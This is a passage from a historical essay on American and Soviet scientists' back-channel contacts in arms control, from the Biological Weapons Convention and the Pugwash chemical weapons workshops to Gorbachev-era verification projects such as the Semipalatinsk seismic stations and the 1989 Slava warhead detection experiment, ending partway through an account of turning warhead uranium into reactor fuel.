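Politics probably mattered more. Robinson notes that the United States and the Soviet Union each found a treaty without verification acceptable, apparently for different reasons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons and thought they had little military value, so Soviet cheating may have looked like a tolerable risk. The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors throughout the test ban talks, and it had a biological weapons programme to hide.

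After signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded that programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian biotechnology and drug enterprise. Thousands of scientists and technicians worked on weapons there and in military laboratories. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

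### What friendships among scientists could not show

The study group's members had hoped that research across the blocs would reduce secrecy, and some of this research did take place. Konstantin Sinyak, a Soviet microbiologist, worked in Stockholm on the rapid detection of germs, while a Swedish colleague did the same in Prague. These scientists may have been entirely sincere, but they could not know, or could not say, what their governments were doing in closed laboratories.

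The study group also did not test Soviet openness. Soviet scientists joined some discussions of inspection methods, but SIPRI's trial included no Soviet or American laboratories. A successful visit to a vaccine institute in Warsaw or Zagreb was evidence about that institute, and perhaps about the method, but not about Soviet intentions.

Some Soviet scientists also wanted the weapons programme. According to former members of the programme, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, urged the leadership to apply new genetic techniques to weapons. The Academy also sponsored the Soviet Pugwash group. Soviet academicians were valuable contacts for arms control because they had easy access to leaders, but that access was just as useful to an academician who wanted to promote weapons.

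Meselson's experience shows how personal contact could both help and mislead. In 1979 more than sixty people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Pugwash contacts helped Meselson become the first American expert to see medical records of the outbreak, according to the organisation's history on the Nobel Prize website. After talking with Soviet doctors in the 1980s, he considered the meat explanation plausible.

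In 1992 Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk. They traced where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, which showed that the anthrax had escaped from there. Meselson's earlier conversations had been useful because they gave him information that no other American expert had. But his contacts could tell him only what they knew or were allowed to say, and he needed independent evidence to find the cause.

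The Soviet violation showed that scientists' trust in each other was a poor substitute for inspection. It does not prove that the convention was a mistake, since the United States had given up its weapons before the treaty existed and Moscow might have expanded its programme in any case. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a legally binding addition to the convention with some means of checking compliance. Pugwash held meetings alongside these talks, including one in September 1997 with 47 participants from 20 countries (Feakes 1997, *Geneva meeting on Strengthening the BWC*). The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

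### The chemical weapons workshops

The 1972 convention required its members to continue negotiating on chemical weapons. By the mid-1970s most governments had lost interest, and SIPRI had moved on to other subjects. Pugwash formed a new study group, which included a Soviet scientist on its steering committee and first met in Helsinki in April 1974. Over the next 18 years it held 25 meetings, attended by 312 people from 38 countries.

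This time the group concentrated on verification from the start. One project examined an American proposal to track phosphorus. Nerve gases contain phosphorus, so if inspectors knew how much entered a country's chemical industry and where it went, a large unexplained loss might point to secret production. Finnish and Dutch laboratories compared ways of identifying traces of chemical weapons in dirty, diluted samples, the kind inspectors would have to work with after a factory had cleaned its equipment.

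The study group also visited working chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979 and Switzerland in 1982. A visit to East Germany, planned for 1980, took place in 1987. Pugwash describes it as the first by Western chemical weapons specialists to a chemical complex in the Eastern bloc. Preparing for these visits gave chemical companies an early idea of what a treaty would require of them.

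The group kept meeting when official talks stalled. American and Soviet negotiations were at a standstill when it met in Geneva in March 1982, and Pugwash blamed the standstill largely on American allegations of chemical warfare in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Serious multilateral negotiations began only in 1984. More diplomats and government experts then began coming to the workshops, and by 1992 they outnumbered the group's traditional participants.

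The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. An international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to military sites and private chemical plants.

Other events, which did not depend on the workshops, did more to bring the treaty about. UN investigators established that Iraq had used mustard gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and in 1989 representatives of 149 countries met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol. Better relations between Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet Union's new willingness to accept inspectors, removed the main political obstacle.

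Pugwash more plausibly influenced the treaty's details. In 1990 the study group and SIPRI examined the trade in thiodiglycol, which Iraq had bought to make mustard gas but which the textile industry also uses. They worked out the chemical's normal pattern of production and consumption so that they could compare methods of detecting diversion to weapons. Robinson says this work had a concrete influence on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. But he thinks the chemical industry might have cooperated with the negotiators without Pugwash, though probably more slowly and with more friction.

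## Where did the same networks fail under Brezhnev?

The scientists who discussed missile defence also discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests, missiles with several warheads, and the armies facing each other in Europe. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, approved the ABM Treaty, but the scientists got little of what they wanted on these three issues. Because many of the same people were involved, the failures help to show what the scientists needed besides a good argument.

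### A test ban with a high limit

Pugwash scientists kept arguing for a ban on the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev instead signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Weapons designers could still do a great deal below that limit.

The 150-kiloton limit was far higher than the instruments alone required, even allowing for the difficulty of identifying explosions. Under the American formula of the late 1950s, an explosion of that size has a magnitude of about 5.4. A dense network could detect explosions down to roughly magnitude 4, which corresponds to only 1.4 kilotons.

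The threshold also required each side to estimate how large the other's tests were, a problem that a complete ban would have avoided. By the same formula, an error of 0.2 in the magnitude doubles or halves the estimated yield, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like an illegal one of 300.

A complete test ban had opponents in both countries. American weapons laboratories had long warned that the Soviet Union could hide small tests. The Soviet Union wanted to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, but these explosions could also be used to test bombs. Early in 1974 Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, advised Kissinger to raise the "closely interrelated" issue of these explosions if Moscow brought up a test ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*.

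The first two links hardly mattered here, because Soviet diplomats had supported a complete test ban for years, though without the inspections Washington wanted. The chain broke at the decision, in both capitals. The 1963 treaty had also made a complete ban harder to achieve. Von Hippel suggests that a Soviet halt to testing in 1985 drew a weak public response because underground tests had ended the fallout that frightened people. Underground testing had already ended that fallout by 1974. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a complete ban again from 1977 to 1980, without success.

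### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) can send each of its warheads to a different target. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. With single warheads, it would need 2,000 missiles to attack the whole enemy force. With three warheads per missile, it would need only 667 and could keep 333 in reserve. MIRVs therefore made a first strike more tempting.

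American scientists saw the danger of MIRVs early. At the Moscow meeting of December 1967, Paul Doty named them among the developments that threatened the strategic balance. In the papers that include their *Notes from Washington Meeting*, the Americans acknowledged that the Soviets might well see the American programme as destabilising, and noted that there was no sign yet of a Soviet one.

A ban on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets, would have been difficult to verify. Jerome Wiesner told the Moscow meeting that launchers were the only practical thing to count, although a missile with several warheads was not militarily equal to a missile with one. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are inside the missile. Flight tests are easier to observe from a distance, so the best chance of a ban was to stop MIRVs before the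 tests were complete.

The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968, days before Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion helped delay official talks, and the first American MIRVs entered service in 1970. That year each government proposed a MIRV ban that the other was likely to refuse. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet territory, while the Soviet proposal prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

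The 1972 agreements left MIRVs unrestricted. The United States had fewer missiles than the Soviet Union and relied on MIRVs to compensate. Officials preparing to defend the agreements expected critics to say that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles, according to the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972). In August 1972, three months after the two governments signed, George Rathjens wrote a paper on controlling MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973.

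The networks failed first in Washington. On missile defence, McNamara had made much the same case to Kosygin as the scientists were making to their Soviet colleagues. But on MIRVs, a Soviet academician who accepted the American scientists' advice would have had to recommend restraint that the American government itself rejected. The United States also kept deploying MIRVs after the ABM Treaty, which suggests that Aleksandr Shchukin was at least partly right in 1967 to doubt that ABMs had caused them.

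### Soviet forces in Europe

In July 1972 SADS, the small Soviet-American study group, discussed reducing conventional forces through budget cuts. Franklin Long had written a paper that month on agreed reductions in military spending. The idea was attractive because each government could choose what to give up, and the two would not have to agree how many tanks were worth one aircraft. But Western governments did not believe the defence budget that the Soviet Union published, so they could not have checked a cut.

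Official talks on forces in Central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. The Soviet Defence Ministry and General Staff controlled nearly all military planning. Academicians had some standing to question missile defences, because scientists had helped design them, but much less to question how many tank divisions the army needed.

Soviet troops also kept Eastern European governments in line, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia showed, and the argument that large armies frightened NATO did not address this purpose. A Soviet leader could make large cuts, as Khrushchev had done, but Brezhnev had little reason to, and the scientists had no strong ally near him on this issue. This is probably why their back channel failed here. Western European members of Pugwash workshops later developed plans for armies suited only to defence, which Soviet officials were willing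 to consider under Gorbachev.

### How the contacts weakened

The invasion of Czechoslovakia interrupted the scientists' contacts only briefly. Doty, Wiesner, Long and the chemist George Kistiakowsky cabled Mikhail Millionshchikov on 1 September 1968, and he visited the United States the following April. In October 1969, a reporter for Time watched Millionshchikov learning to throw a Frisbee with Marshall Shulman at a Pugwash conference in Sochi.

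Judging by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences catalogue, SADS met at least seven times between October 1969 and August 1975. That is more often than in the years when the two sides were first arguing about ABMs, so a lack of meetings cannot explain most of the failures. It may explain the failure on MIRVs, because the group did not meet between December 1967 and October 1969, when a ban on testing them would have been most useful.

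The deaths of Lev Artsimovich and Millionshchikov in the spring of 1973 did more lasting damage. The Americans had hoped to meet the Soviet group that summer but had to wait until February 1974. The physicist Moisei Markov took over as Doty's counterpart. The two dead men had known the Americans for years, and Artsimovich had a reputation for independence. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, recalled telling Millionshchikov in the 1960s that Artsimovich had said defensive weapons might become destabilising. Millionshchikov replied that Artsimovich always thought the opposite of everyone else. Stone dated Artsimovich's remark to 1956. If that date is right, Artsimovich did not need Americans to teach him the argument.

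SADS ended because the Ford Foundation grant that paid for it ran out after its last meeting, in Moscow in August 1975. Pugwash continued, but the American and Soviet academies did not begin regular arms control talks until June 1981.

### Should scientists have broken off contact?

On 29 August 1973 the party newspaper *Pravda* published a letter in which forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences condemned Andrei Sakharov for criticising Soviet policy. The signatories included Markov and Aleksandr Vinogradov, who had attended the 1967 Moscow meeting; Dmitri Skobeltzyn, one of the first Soviet members of Pugwash; and Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president. Western scientists relied on some of these men to carry unwelcome arguments to the Soviet leadership.

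The next day Stone presented a memorandum at a Pugwash conference. His organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, reprinted it in *The Responsibility of Scientists Under Conditions of Detente* (1973). He predicted that better relations between the governments might make relations between the scientists worse. American scientists had kept quiet about Soviet repression because they feared sounding like anti-communist witch-hunters or harming détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. Now that détente had been achieved, they would feel free to protest. The Soviet authorities, meanwhile, might fear Western ideas more and restrict their own scientists further.

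The federation argued that free speech was a security matter because a government that faces no criticism at home can abandon a peaceful policy overnight, as the Soviet Union had done before. It called for protest, but the same argument can justify suspending exchanges. The contacts were supposed to let scientists be candid with foreign colleagues and their own leaders, and scientists who fear punishment cannot be. The Soviet government also wanted Western technology, so American scientists had something to withhold.

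In the late 1970s more than 2,400 American scientists, including 13 Nobel laureates, pledged to severely restrict their cooperation with the Soviet Union, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR* reports. They were protesting the imprisonment of Yuri Orlov, a physicist, and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer scientist, who had monitored Soviet compliance with human rights agreements.

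The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led the State Department to defer all high-level scientific exchanges. Sakharov publicly criticised the invasion. On 22 January 1980 police stopped the Academy car taking him to work, and the authorities exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. The exile order prohibited any contact with foreigners, even by letter, and he had to report to the police every ten days.

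The council of the US National Academy of Sciences responded by voting 10 to 3 to suspend joint meetings with the Soviet Academy for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). Some of the three who voted against apparently wanted stronger measures. The council left individual contacts to each scientist's conscience.

The case for keeping contacts going was also strong. Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community* lists arguments for limited exchanges. A boycott would punish Soviet scientists who had no part in the exile, and visitors to Moscow could meet dissidents. Expanding an existing programme later would also be easier than rebuilding one. Kip Thorne, an American physicist who continued joint research with a Moscow colleague, said that personal contact mattered most "when other channels are breaking down". This is the best argument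 for keeping contacts on arms control, since the danger of nuclear war is likely to be greatest when governments are least willing to talk.

Some scientists did both. The Committee of Concerned Scientists and the New York Academy of Sciences sponsored a physics conference in April 1980 at the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, a scientist the authorities had barred from emigrating. The National Academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May and proposed talks to the Soviet Academy in June, while its own suspension was still in force.

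The Soviet Academy asked the party's Central Committee for permission to accept the proposal. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces the secret decision of 16 December 1980, in which five party secretaries approved preliminary talks and required the Academy to submit its delegates and their instructions for approval. A channel to the leadership was open again, though the party's control was as tight as ever.

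Neither policy did much for Sakharov, who stayed in Gorky until December 1986. Suspending general exchanges while keeping arms control talks was probably the best choice available, because it denied the Soviet government something it wanted without closing the channel most relevant to nuclear war. But even the restored channel could achieve little while Brezhnev was dying. *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control* (The Harvard Crimson, 1982) quotes Doty after three days of talks in Moscow in October 1982. He said his Soviet friends were "very glum" and could do little about their problems until Brezhnev had a successor.

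### What missile defence had that the others lacked

| Issue | American government's position | What the Soviet side would have to give up | Could each side check from a distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMs | Wanted limits by 1967 | A defence of doubtful value | Mostly, because the radars and launch sites were large |
| Complete test ban | Supported it for years, but wanted inspections | Weapons tests and civil explosions | Doubtful for small tests |
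| MIRVs | Was already building them | The chance to catch up | Flight tests, but not warheads on finished missiles |
| Conventional forces | Wanted Soviet reductions | Superior numbers and a hold on Eastern Europe | Some troops and equipment, but not budgets |

The ABM case had all three advantages. The American government agreed with its scientists, Soviet leaders had relatively little to lose, and neither country needed inspectors on the other's territory. The scientists created none of these conditions, which is another reason to be cautious about how much credit they deserve for the ABM Treaty.

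Four cases are too few to show which advantage mattered most. Even if each of the three advantages were simply present or absent, there would be eight possible combinations, and the only success had all three. The cases also affected each other. The same negotiators dealt with ABMs and MIRVs, and a government may have accepted limits on one because it was keeping the other.

The failures suggest that regular meetings and mutual trust are not enough. SADS had both in the early 1970s but made no visible difference on MIRVs or conventional forces.

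## What did American and Soviet scientists achieve together under Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. One of his advisers, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, already knew many of the American scientists working on arms control. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov let Americans monitor a nuclear test site, inspect a disputed radar and measure the radiation from a warhead. The visits gave American supporters of arms control better arguments at home. Their effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge, because Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race.

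### Velikhov and his committee

The scientists' talks had restarted before Gorbachev came to power. The US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) had been meeting a Soviet counterpart since June 1981. Paul Doty helped found CISAC as a successor to SADS. Its members included Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons.

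In early 1983 Garwin and Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. That August the Soviet Union stopped testing them and proposed a treaty that, according to von Hippel, owed a good deal to a draft by Garwin and a colleague. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study based on internal Soviet documents, describes these steps as partly a reaction to scientists' efforts and partly a continuation of earlier Soviet policy.

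In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme on systems, many of them based in space, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Velikhov responded that spring by forming the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He had succeeded Lev Artsimovich as head of fusion research and Mikhail Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the Academy. Both men had discussed ABMs with the Americans in the 1960s. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, was Velikhov's deputy on the committee and later succeeded him as chairman.

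Velikhov told Frank von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the debate on missile defence with the roles reversed. Soviet scientists would now argue against defences, and American scientists would take the argument to Washington. In an open letter, Soviet scientists asked their American colleagues whether they had changed their minds since the ABM Treaty. Only the Federation of American Scientists replied directly, saying it had not changed its mind. Its director, Jeremy Stone, and its chairman, von Hippel, went to Moscow that November, although the federation had joined a partial boycott over the treatment of Andrei Sakharov.

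In December 1984 the party's Central Committee asked Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and Velikhov soon became a close adviser to him. In *Citizen Scientist*, a published interview (Von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), von Hippel recalls that he and his American colleagues hoped the Soviet scientists were influential but had never heard of Gorbachev.

Velikhov could take American proposals to Gorbachev, the only person able to overrule the military and the many senior officials who opposed opening secret sites to foreigners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat*, Velikhov told an American colleague that Gorbachev personally had to approve the visits.

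### Cheap answers to Star Wars

Velikhov's committee argued that the Soviet Union should not copy SDI, because Soviet forces could defeat a space-based defence for much less than the defence would cost. The committee published its analysis as a book in 1986, using descriptions of SDI from American magazines and simple physics calculations. Soviet citizens had never seen such an open discussion of future weapons, and some wrote letters demanding that the authors be prosecuted.

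A space-based missile defence works best against a missile while its engines are still burning, because the flame is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warheads. Podvig lists several countermeasures that specialists discussed at the time. Faster-burning engines would leave the defence less time to act. A rotating missile would spread a laser's heat over its whole surface. Decoys could confuse the sensors, and cheap interceptors could attack the satellites.

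Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that the committee helped persuade Gorbachev to announce such an "asymmetric response". Podvig's documents suggest that this took longer than one would expect given Velikhov's access. Velikhov also led an official commission, which concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Yet on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved large research programmes on missile defence, including defences in space. The arms industry had used SDI to win support for projects that mostly existed already.

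Soviet leaders ordered a coordinated programme of countermeasures only on 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, where Reagan refused to limit SDI. They approved it the following summer, and by September 1987 work on the main Soviet laser spacecraft had stopped. The scientists had described a cheaper response before the leaders wanted one, but the military and the defence industry also did their own studies, so the scientists can claim only part of the credit.

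The Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to keep refusing cuts in offensive weapons until Washington limited SDI. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone told Soviet colleagues that the cuts should come first. Evangelista quotes him as saying that "if both sides go ahead with disarmament, there can be no Star Wars". Stone expected SDI to lose political support in the United States once the Soviet arsenal was shrinking, so he thought the Soviet Union did not need new legal promises beforehand. As an American, he could tell Soviet officials something about American politics that they might not know.

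Sakharov reached the same conclusion. When Stone and von Hippel visited his Moscow flat on 11 February 1987, shortly after his return from exile, he told them he planned to advise the government to cut offensive weapons without waiting for limits on SDI. The KGB had bugged the flat, and its head sent Gorbachev extracts from the conversation. Three days after the visit, Sakharov made his case to an international forum of scientists that Velikhov had organised.

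The KGB transcript is unusually good evidence that a scientists' argument reached a Soviet leader, but it is not evidence that the argument persuaded him. The underlined passages, which von Hippel presumes Gorbachev marked, are mostly about how many weapons each side had, and other advisers were already making Stone's case in private.

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty put no limits on SDI, but Podvig thinks the countermeasures programme gave Soviet leaders the confidence to sign it anyway. If so, the scientists' technical advice probably helped more than Stone's prediction, because a leader who could defeat SDI cheaply did not need to know whether Congress would keep funding it.

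### Seismic stations at Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new weapons and refused to join him. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small tests at its main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

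That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union might let a private foreign group monitor the site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea, but the Soviet foreign ministry did not want it. Stone suggested that Cochran try the Academy of Sciences instead. When von Hippel visited Velikhov in April 1986, Velikhov asked him for ideas, and they arranged a workshop in Moscow for May.

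Three groups had plans for monitoring the site. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, could not take part unless the United States also stopped testing. A seismologist at the US Geological Survey needed permission from the Reagan administration. That left the NRDC, whose chairman signed an agreement with Velikhov to set up three stations around each country's main test site. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. A team of academic seismologists then took 20 tons of equipment to the Soviet Union and began setting up the first station on 9 July.

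Velikhov told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's top body, had objected to the project and that Gorbachev suggested dropping it. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story may well be true, but it rests on Velikhov's word. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the Central Committee's formal permission, in which the committee also told the propaganda department to exploit the experiment. To satisfy the military, the Americans agreed to switch off their instruments if Soviet tests resumed. The stations could therefore support Gorbachev's claim that testing had stopped, but could not measure a Soviet test.

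The seismologists first placed portable instruments on a granite outcrop to measure background noise. They later put permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because the higher frequencies helped to distinguish earthquakes from explosions.

Scientists could also use the higher frequencies to answer an old argument against a test ban, that a country could wait for an earthquake and hide a test in its tremors. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979, when an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands coincided with a Soviet test of about half a kiloton. The earthquake hid the test completely at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations a second, but at 3.2 to 5.2 the earthquake's signal was much weaker and the test appeared as a tall, narrow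 peak.

In 1987 the Soviet side set off 20 tons of chemical explosive at the test site to show the sensitivity of the stations about 100 kilometres away, as Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). The Americans did the same in Nevada a year later. By the American formula of the late 1950s, an underground nuclear explosion of that size would have a magnitude of about 2.8, far below what seismologists then thought a dense world network could reliably detect. But watching a known test site from nearby is much easier than watching a whole country, so the project could not settle whether a government might muffle a test in a cavity elsewhere.

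### From a House vote to a treaty

The stations had their clearest effect in Washington. Cochran and his colleagues told moderate Democrats in Congress what they had seen in Kazakhstan, and Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording in the House. In August 1986 the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

Most of those who say the project influenced Congress took part in it or supported a test ban, so an opponent's testimony is more convincing. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked for the Pentagon official Richard Perle, said their office had made verification its main public objection to a ban because Perle considered it a "showstopper". Nawrocki complained that the NRDC was trying to undermine this objection.

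The House measure did not become law, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Supporters needed six years to win enough votes in the Senate. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that allowed up to 15 more American tests before 30 September 1996, to check repairs to unsafe or unreliable warheads. After that date, the United States had to stop testing if other countries had stopped. The law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. President Clinton's administration decided it did not need the tests, and negotiations in Geneva produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

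The stations helped supporters of a ban win an early vote and keep the issue under discussion, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to get the law passed. By the time the Senate changed its mind in 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the recordings were six years old.

The treaty has not come into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has nevertheless complied since 1998. American officials have accused Russia and China of small tests since then, but von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence against China ambiguous and say there is none against Russia.

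### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required each country to build its early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide interceptors defending the interior. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. The Reagan administration said the radar violated the treaty and was meant for battle management, which means tracking incoming warheads precisely enough to direct interceptors at them.

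In a 1986 interview for the television series *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Velikhov gave the official Soviet explanation when asked about the radar. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, admitted privately in a memo that December that the radar broke the treaty.

Velikhov first tried to open a different site. In February 1987 he proposed letting Americans visit Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. In a reply that Hoffman found, party officials refused because visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was.

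That September Cochran was in Moscow with three members of Congress, who had just visited the seismic stations. At about six one evening Velikhov telephoned him to say they would fly to Siberia at midnight. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video at the radar. They concluded that it was built for early warning, because the building could not withstand nearby nuclear explosions and they calculated from the spacing of the receivers that its wavelengths were too long for battle management.

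This was right, but the CIA had already reached the same conclusion in a secret report of June 1986. The CIA also found that the Soviet Union had chosen an illegal site to save money and stay close to transport. The scientists' visit corrected a public exaggeration, but the radar was still illegal.

The following month Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the Soviet Union had to dismantle it. In November senior Soviet ministers still hoped for American concessions in exchange. Moscow admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down only in 1989. The visit made secrecy harder to defend, but Shultz's refusal to compromise better explains the dismantling.

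### Finding a warhead on a ship

American ships and submarines could carry nuclear cruise missiles close enough to reach Moscow. The Soviet Union wanted to limit these missiles in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation. American officials said this was impossible, because nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from an ordinary one without an intrusive inspection.

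In 1987 the head of a Soviet geochemistry institute told Velikhov that he could detect warheads from kilometres away. Sagdeev recalls the explanation that neutrons from a warhead on a ship would turn some of the argon in the air into a radioactive form, leaving a trail behind the ship. Velikhov had access to Gorbachev and passed on the flawed idea within weeks, before anyone had checked it. In December Gorbachev announced that his country could verify the presence of warheads on ships without boarding them. Other senior scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the method would not work, but according to Sagdeev, officials kept the letter from him.

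Sagdeev and von Hippel set up a joint study of what detectors could do. At a meeting in Florida in February 1988, the Soviet scientists presented a paper in which they found no technical basis for Gorbachev's announcement. Soviet scientists had rarely contradicted their leader so directly in front of Americans.

Cochran then suggested an experiment, and Velikhov persuaded Gorbachev to allow it. On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, off Yalta. The ship carried one nuclear cruise missile in a launch tube on its deck. The teams tried several methods:

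| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, directly above the warhead | Identified uranium and plutonium |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube | Similar measurements, with less detail |
| Geochemistry institute's gamma-ray detector | On a ship passing alongside | Found nothing |
| Kurchatov Institute's neutron detector | On a passing helicopter | Detected the warhead from up to 70 metres |

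The American instrument used a germanium crystal to measure the energy of gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays at particular energies. In about 20 minutes, the detector recorded the energies given off by uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main explosive materials in warheads, through 8 centimetres of steel. It also found traces of uranium-232, which forms only in reactors, so some of the warhead's uranium must have been in one.

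The helicopter's detector measured neutrons instead. Plutonium in warheads contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms occasionally split by themselves and release neutrons. At 70 metres the detector picked up about one neutron a second from the warhead. If this signal weakened only with the square of the distance, at 700 metres it would fall to one neutron every 100 seconds, which would be very hard to distinguish from background radiation. Air would weaken it further. This method therefore could not detect a warhead from kilometres away.

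The helicopter offered a possible way to check a ship for warheads without boarding it, but the test was easy because the launch tube was exposed and unshielded and everyone knew where the warhead was. Cochran doubted that the method could find warheads in submarines or deep inside an aircraft carrier. Yuli Khariton, who had directed the first Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory for decades, had objected that the gamma-ray measurements might reveal the warhead's design, and American weapons scientists later found a design that matched the measurements fairly well.

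Despite the experiment, the United States agreed only to a limit outside START of 880 nuclear cruise missiles deployed at sea on each side, with a yearly exchange of numbers. In 1991 both governments decided to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships without any verification. The scientists had worked on verification as a real technical problem, but the governments could agree once they stopped requiring it.

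After the experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to a secret plutonium factory in the Urals and then to Sary Shagan. There they found low-powered lasers, which von Hippel compared to equipment any Western factory could buy. The operators had tried to bounce a beam off a satellite but never detected the reflection.

### A Pugwash letter about tanks

Western Europeans had developed the idea of non-offensive defence in a series of Pugwash workshops. Under this proposal, armies would keep weapons that can stop an invasion and give up those needed to carry one out. Three of its advocates, Anders Boserup, Robert Neild and Albrecht von Mueller, presented it to Gorbachev's advisers at the Moscow forum of February 1987. At a Pugwash meeting in Austria that September, the three men and von Hippel drafted a letter to Gorbachev.

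The letter proposed that each side cut its tanks, strike aircraft, armed helicopters and long-range artillery in Europe to equal numbers, well below what the weaker side then had. For example, if one side had 50,000 tanks and the other 20,000, a limit of 15,000 would require the first to give up 35,000 and the second only 5,000. The Soviet alliance had far more of these weapons than NATO, so Moscow would have had to make much larger cuts than the West.

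A month later Gorbachev replied that the proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem". In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO. According to Von Hippel and Kurokawa, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, had almost exactly the structure proposed in the letter.

But Soviet specialists such as Andrei Kokoshin, a member of Velikhov's group, were already arguing for non-offensive defence, and von Hippel suspects that Kokoshin may have planted the idea of the letter. Gorbachev's reply also implies that he already held a similar view. The letter probably did more to strengthen Soviet reformers than to give Gorbachev new ideas. Pugwash's earlier workshops probably had more influence, since they gave those reformers a detailed Western proposal and people to discuss it with.

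### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unpaid nuclear workers might sell weapons material. That October, Cochran, von Hippel and colleagues held a workshop in Washington for scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories. Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff proposed that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for nuclear power stations.

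Weapons use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235, while a typical reactor needs about 4%. Natural uranium contains 0.7%. Mixing one tonne of weapons uranium with 26 tonnes of natural uranium therefore makes 27 tonnes of reactor fuel:

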